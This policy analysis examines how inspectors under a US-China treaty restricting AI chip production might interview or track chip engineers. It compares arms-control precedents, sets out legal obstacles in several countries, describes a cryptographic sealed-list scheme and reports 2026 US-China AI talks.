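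The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the United States and China conduct the interviews themselves, with a technical body coordinating them. The researcher's home state could oversee an interview to prevent misconduct. An executive council, with the two countries as its first members, would receive the results in reports that kept as much sensitive information confidential as possible. The interview clause does not set a location or give the researcher a right to refuse.

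It is slightly unclear whether this clause covers chip specialists. It applies to people who have worked on restricted research or now work in a neighbouring field, and the draft restricts research into making better AI chips, so an engineer developing a new lithography process seems to be covered. But the commentary describes monitoring chip engineers as optional, and suggests that watching the companies would be cheaper because a small group cannot build a fab on its own.

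The size of the chip workforce explains the hesitation about access. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, while ten of the main chip companies employ 896,000 people. That total includes people who don't work on chips, such as Samsung employees who make televisions and Huawei employees who sell phones, and the draft guesses that only a few thousand researchers are crucial. Interviewing that many people is manageable, but it would be harder to get two rival governments to agree on who they are.

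Even this ambitious AI draft would leave the two powers in control of inspections on their own soil. A challenge inspection would need the consensus of the draft's executive council, so at first either country could block one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's executive council votes to stop it. The AI draft goes further than the convention on one point, by letting foreign officials inspect people leaving a suspected site.

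*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes 28 verification mechanisms. For finding secret projects, it ranks interviews below whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. It, too, would let the home country oversee the interviews. It revives Lewis Bohn's idea of using lie detectors, but acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable. It would monitor chips mostly by asking foundries and chip-design software companies to watch for forbidden work.

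The same paper expects countries to make restricted research a crime, perhaps with prison sentences. That would undermine the interviews, because inspectors would be asking researchers whether they had committed a serious offence. The entry on interviews does not offer immunity, or even the partial protection that Law No. 25 gave for past work in occupied Germany.

### Whether interviews are feasible within a year and have precedents

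*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is optimistic about interviews because they need no new technology and inspectors have used them before. It estimates that interviews could start in less than a year, but it assumes substantial political will, so the estimate applies only if both governments are willing.

A year is probably a fair estimate of the time needed to hire and train interviewers, but it is little help in predicting how long consent will take. American audit inspectors took testimony from Chinese accountants within three months of the 2022 agreement, but reaching that agreement had taken a decade of talks and a threat to delist Chinese companies. The Western European Union's convention on inspections never took effect.

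*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent, but the Convention's supervised interviews cover only staff at a plant under inspection. The paper proposes interviewing researchers because of their skills, wherever they work, and asking whether they have broken the rules. The nearest precedent for such interviews is Iraq. If the home country oversaw the interviews, the proposal would be closer to the Convention, but would still cover more people and more subjects.

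Some of the draft treaty's precedents are weaker. Its commentary compares its interviews to nuclear inspectors' conversations with operators under the Additional Protocol, which a government can refuse. The commentary also mentions the Alsos mission and the American programme that recruited German rocket engineers after the war as examples of how states have contained dangerous research. In both cases, the scientists' country had just lost a war.

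A more useful example in the commentary is the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994 and paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. Foreign governments funded the projects and could check on them, so they learned the names of many weapons scientists and what they were now working on. Russia, a peer of the countries that paid, accepted the arrangement when it could hardly pay the scientists itself. In 2010, after its finances had recovered, it announced that it would leave. The centre is evidence that peers can trade access to specialists for money, but the United States and China can both afford to pay their own chip engineers.

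### American obstacles

Under American law, telling a foreigner about controlled technology counts as an export, even if the conversation takes place in the United States. The draft treaty mentions this rule on "deemed exports" as a way for countries to contain restricted research, but the rule would also apply to inspectors' interviews. An engineer who explained to a Chinese inspector how he keeps the layers of a chip aligned might need a licence from the Commerce Department. This would be true even if the inspector worked for an international body, because the rule depends on the listener's nationality.

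This obstacle is smaller than it first appears. The rule covers information needed to develop, make or use a product, which does not include the dates an engineer worked at a plant. The export regulations also contain an exception for official inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Commerce Department could write another for chips. But the rule could still limit follow-up questions, and an interviewer who cannot discuss the work in detail has trouble telling a true account from a rehearsed one.

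Companies would worry about the same follow-up questions. Some of this fear may be exaggerated if Gilli and colleagues are right that the hard part of making lithography machines is years of trial and error, since a two-hour conversation cannot transfer much of that experience. But one sentence from an engineer about a material that failed could save a competitor months of work.

Defence work creates a harder problem because engineers may be legally barred from telling a foreign inspector where they have been. Intel, for instance, has a US government award of up to $3 billion to make chips for the military under a programme called Secure Enclave. If an engineer had spent seven months on a classified production line and could not say so, an inspector would be unable to tell him from someone who was hiding work on a secret fab.

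An American engineer can also decline to talk, and the Constitution limits Congress's power to make him. Many would have reason to decline, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens to support the state's intelligence work. An American company would therefore assume that a Chinese inspector had to pass anything useful to Chinese intelligence.

Engineers born in China would be in the worst position. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage in which it also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose ties to China. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The department ended the initiative after critics argued that it had encouraged suspicion of people of Chinese descent.

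If Chinese inspectors could choose whom to question, they could damage an engineer's career just by asking for her, because her employer and the FBI might wonder why they had picked her. If she had parents in Shanghai, she might fear that refusing an interview would have consequences for them. Selecting interviewees at random would remove most of the suspicion, but it would not ease her fear for her parents.

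### Chinese obstacles

China's secrecy laws are broad, and an engineer may not know in advance which answers they forbid. The revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, protects state secrets and other documents and data that concern national security or national interests. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, requires people who handle secrets to get permission to travel abroad, and restricts their travel and employment for a period after they leave the job.

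Paid conversations with specialists have already led to prosecutions in China. In May 2023 Chinese security officers raided Capvision, a consultancy that connected clients, many of them foreign, with experts in Chinese industries. State television reported that a researcher at a state-owned company had received six years in prison for passing on secrets through such consultations. A treaty interview would be lawful if China authorised it, but an engineer who remembered the case would want written authorisation for each question.

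Travel limits also conflict with the recommendation to hold interviews in neutral locations. In 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports. A government that worries about its engineers travelling abroad is unlikely to send them to Geneva to meet foreigners in private. The draft treaty also obliges countries to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, so an interview abroad would give engineers an opportunity to defect. China has some reason to take that risk seriously, since the CIA published recruitment videos in Chinese in May 2025.

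A further obstacle is that some staff at the Shenzhen lithography laboratory that Reuters described reportedly worked under false names. To give inspectors an honest list, China would have to reveal who they were. Some had worked for ASML, which might sue them or ask Dutch prosecutors to investigate, so the engineers would have a reason to keep their aliases whether or not the laboratory had broken any treaty.

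The two countries would therefore object to different questions. American officials could probably let an engineer say where he worked, unless it was a military site, but would stop him from describing how he did the work. Chinese officials might worry less about techniques that Western companies already know than about questions that could reveal the location and staff of an undisclosed laboratory. Inspectors looking for a hidden fab mainly need to know where people have been, so the rules they want would require a bigger concession from China.

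### Engineers who live in neither country

A bilateral agreement would miss a large part of the workforce. Of the employees at the ten companies in the draft treaty's count, about 230,000 work for companies based in the United States and 228,000 for companies based in China. The other 438,000, nearly half, work for companies based in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The count leaves out Japan, whose firms make lithography machines and many of the chemicals and tools that fabs need.

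Taiwan would find such access hardest to accept, because a Chinese official who questioned a TSMC engineer in Hsinchu would be asking for information that Taiwanese law is meant to keep from China. A 2022 amendment to Taiwan's National Security Act made passing core technologies to China a crime punishable by up to 12 years in prison, and the government's list of these technologies includes advanced chipmaking. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three people over the alleged theft of secrets from TSMC's newest process.

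The draft treaty's safeguard, oversight by the home state, would cause another dispute, because Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and could insist that it was the home state. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping warned President Trump at their November 2026 meeting that mishandling Taiwan could set back relations. Taiwan lost its place in the United Nations in 1971, but nuclear inspectors still work there under an arrangement that involves the United States. The same kind of arrangement could partly solve the problem by letting international staff interview Taiwanese engineers without Chinese officials present, if Beijing accepted the results.

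South Korea already keeps a list something like a personnel declaration for its own use. Under a 2022 law, the government can designate key specialists in strategic technologies at their employers' request. The employers can then restrict moves to foreign competitors and, if they suspect a leak, ask for the specialists' travel records. The list shows that a democracy can keep track of its chip engineers without questioning them all. South Korea would probably be very reluctant to show it to China, which has tried to hire the same people.

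Japan and the Netherlands are more used to inspectors. Both admit chemical and nuclear inspectors, and the Netherlands hosts the headquarters of the chemical inspectorate. European privacy law would not let ASML give a foreign government a list of its engineers without a legal basis, but a treaty could provide one. Japan has tightened its rules on sharing technology with people under foreign influence. China imprisoned a Japanese drug-company employee for espionage in July 2025, so Japanese companies might hesitate to lend their experts as inspectors there.

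All four would also want something in return. The draft treaty gives the right to conduct interviews to the United States and China, so both could question a Dutch engineer, while Dutch officials could not question engineers in Shanghai or Arizona. Governments asked for such a concession may well demand a place on the interviewing team.

### One lithography engineer in each country

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to limit the production of AI chips, and each lets the other's inspectors visit its declared fabs. Lin Yue runs lithography machines at a fab in Shanghai, and Paul Becker does the same job in Arizona. Both were away from their fabs for seven months last year, and the inspectors suspect that each was helping to start up an undeclared fab. How much the inspectors can find out depends on which existing inspection rules the treaty copies.

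| Question | START's rules | The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for routine inspections | Resolution 1441's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do inspectors have the engineer's name? | No | Only if they come across it at the plant | Yes, with the names of former staff |
| Who answers? | The escort | The engineer, until an official objects | The engineer |
| Who else is present? | The escort speaks for the plant | A government representative | Nobody, unless the inspectors allow it |
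| What happens to the question about the seven months? | It falls outside the visit | After an objection, it goes to the government in writing | The engineer has to deal with it directly |
| Where could the interview be? | There is no interview | In effect, at the plant | Anywhere the inspectors choose |

Under START's rules, the two countries would get the same poor result. Inspectors might notice that a lithography machine had stood idle and ask their escort why. The escort could blame a shortage of spare parts, and the inspectors would leave without hearing of Lin or Becker.

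The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules would produce different results in the two countries. An engineer in China would probably come to the interview, because her employer and the government would want the visit to go well, but she would give approved answers with an official beside her. An engineer in the United States might decline to talk, and the inspectors would record this as a failure of American cooperation. China could thus look more open than the United States because it had more control over its engineers. A treaty that borrowed these rules would need to distinguish an engineer's refusal from a government's, perhaps by letting the engineer confirm the choice to a neutral lawyer.

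Neither country would lose much if the engineers had moved permanently to the hidden fab, because Lin and Becker would no longer work at the plant under inspection.

Resolution 1441's rules come closest to what the inspectors need. Under those rules, inspectors could take Lin and her family abroad and ask her, without a witness, where she had been. She might still lie if she wanted to go home. Becker would be harder to reach, because Washington could offer him the interview but could not simply order him to go abroad. If Congress passed a law to compel his testimony, he would probably give it in front of an American official, so the interview would not be private.

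A treaty between the United States and China would also lack a comparable penalty for refusing access. Iraq faced sanctions and then an invasion, whereas the worst that either country could ordinarily do to the other under a treaty is to leave it. No sensible president would give up limits on Chinese chip production because one engineer in Shanghai missed an interview. Copying the resolution's wording would therefore not recreate the pressure that made Iraq present its scientists to inspectors, and even under that pressure Iraq presented rather few.

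### Headcounts, sealed lists and limited questions

Negotiators would have more success with designs that reveal less. The simplest is a headcount like the ones Japanese laboratories filed in 1946. For chips, a plain total would be too easy to manipulate, because a fab could replace thirty veterans with thirty graduates. A useful headcount would group engineers by speciality and years of experience, and list arrivals and departures for each group. It would expose few secrets and identify nobody, but it would have missed much of the Shenzhen project, which recruited veterans of a foreign company instead of drawing heavily on China's declared fabs.

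A **sealed list** would go further without handing a rival's intelligence service a directory of people to recruit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the general method, cryptographic escrow, in which a country commits itself to a full set of encrypted information and later reveals parts of it. For chip specialists it could work as follows:

1. The government writes a record for each specialist, with a name, an employer, a speciality and a long random number.
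2. It runs every record through a hash function, which turns the record into a short code. Nobody can work back from the code to the record, and changing one letter of the record would change the code.
3. It gives the inspectors the codes and keeps the records.
4. When the inspectors pick a code, the government shows them the record behind it. They run the record through the same function and check that they get the same code.

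The random number is needed because names are easy to guess. Without it, an intelligence service could run the names of speakers at a chip conference through the function and see which were on the list.

A small sample can then reveal that many engineers have disappeared. If the government seals a list of 2,000 engineers and 300 of them later move to a hidden fab, inspectors who open 20 records at random and ask to meet those people have about a 96 per cent chance of selecting at least one of the missing 300. The inspectors would learn only one per cent of the names.

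The method works much less well when a government hides only a few people. If 40 of the 2,000 records contained aliases, the inspectors would have to open 100 to have an 87 per cent chance of finding one. Even then, they might not recognise it as an alias unless somebody knew the person. The government could also leave engineers off the sealed list, and there would then be no code to open for them. The inspectors could catch some omissions by picking people inside declared fabs and asking to see their records, but this would miss anyone who had always worked elsewhere.

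A government could also fly the missing engineers back for the meeting. Short notice would make that harder, but the inspectors would still need to question the engineers.

Agreed questions would help here. There could be as few as three: where the engineer worked in each month of the past year, what kind of machine she worked on, and whether anyone had asked her to work at an undeclared plant. The answers would not reveal a process recipe, and an American engineer could give most of them without an export licence. Governments can rehearse answers to fixed questions. To compensate, interviewers could question several people separately and compare their dates and details, since 20 engineers who really worked together would remember roughly the same delays and breakdowns.

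Military work would need an exception. Each country might be allowed to withhold a few names, say 50, without explanation. Judging by how many engineers TSMC sent to Arizona, a covert fab of significant size would probably need far more people than the exception allowed. The two sides would still have to agree on the number, and the country with more secret projects would want a higher one. A fixed quota would also become less safe if automation reduced the staff a fab needs.

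Neutral interviewers would be attractive but hard to find. An interviewer has to understand lithography to judge a lithography engineer's account, and almost everyone who does has worked for a company in one of the countries concerned. A Swiss diplomat would be neutral but, without that knowledge, easy to fool. Retired engineers might be suitable if they accepted a ban on working in the industry afterwards and could report only whether an account agreed with the declaration, though their former employers' rivals would still suspect them.

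A jointly built AI system could eventually do some of the interviewing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using such systems to examine sensitive data and report only a harmless conclusion, though it does not apply the idea to interviews. An AI interviewer could ask detailed technical questions, compare the answers and then erase them. Each government would have to believe that the other had not hidden a way to extract the transcripts, and that a clever engineer could not persuade the system to give a favourable verdict. The same paper proposes that verifiers keep logs from AI systems used in chip development. If AI systems do more of that work, their logs may become better evidence than an engineer's memory, and reading them raises fewer human rights questions.

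*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also suggests an alternative to interviews, in which companies would periodically submit statements from five or more employees in different divisions, each declaring that no restricted research was under way. Hiding such research would then require slightly more people to conspire, and an honest employee would have a chance to refuse to sign. But a government could order employees to sign false statements, just as it could coach them for interviews.

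Detailed headcounts and sealed lists seem the easiest of these for both countries to accept, followed by short interviews at declared fabs with an official in the room. These measures would be much better at detecting that several hundred engineers were missing than at finding out what any one of them had done. That would be enough for a treaty meant mainly to prevent a large hidden fab, but not for one that also had to prevent a small team from developing a new lithography machine.

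### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The two governments have started to talk about AI again, at a much more basic level. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 they agreed to a new round of talks about AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials defended the talks as a source of insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably see that advantage too, and would expect Washington to use interviews with engineers the same way.

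Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first session took place in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two countries announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Both governments described the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They did not agree on a name for it, and the Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after the Trump administration's term for AI. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) gives November as the deadline for the next meeting. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the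 US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The incident channel is the most relevant of these steps to inspections. If one country can ask the other about a dangerous AI accident, it might later ask about engineers who have disappeared. Officials would give the answer, as they did under START, but the two governments would at least have some practice asking each other awkward questions.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Satellites cannot show whether an officer or a computer chose a target,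 so verifying the promise would probably involve talking to people.

The leaders disagreed more about rules. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks together and keep AI under human control. Trump opposed global regulation at the same gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Given that position, he is unlikely to ask American engineers to answer a foreign inspector's questions. Xiong also reports that Xi wants relations to rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", which suggests that China would insist on questioning Americans if Americans questioned its engineers.

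The United States and China still had open disputes over AI chips and export controls after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive and a Chinese national have added to the suspicion in Washington, although Bessent said that they did not come up in Shenzhen.

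Bessent also thinks China is probably many years behind in building its own chip industry. An administration that believes this has little reason to give up its lead in exchange for a cap on production, and good reason to keep Chinese inspectors away from the engineers who maintain that lead. AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi will next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
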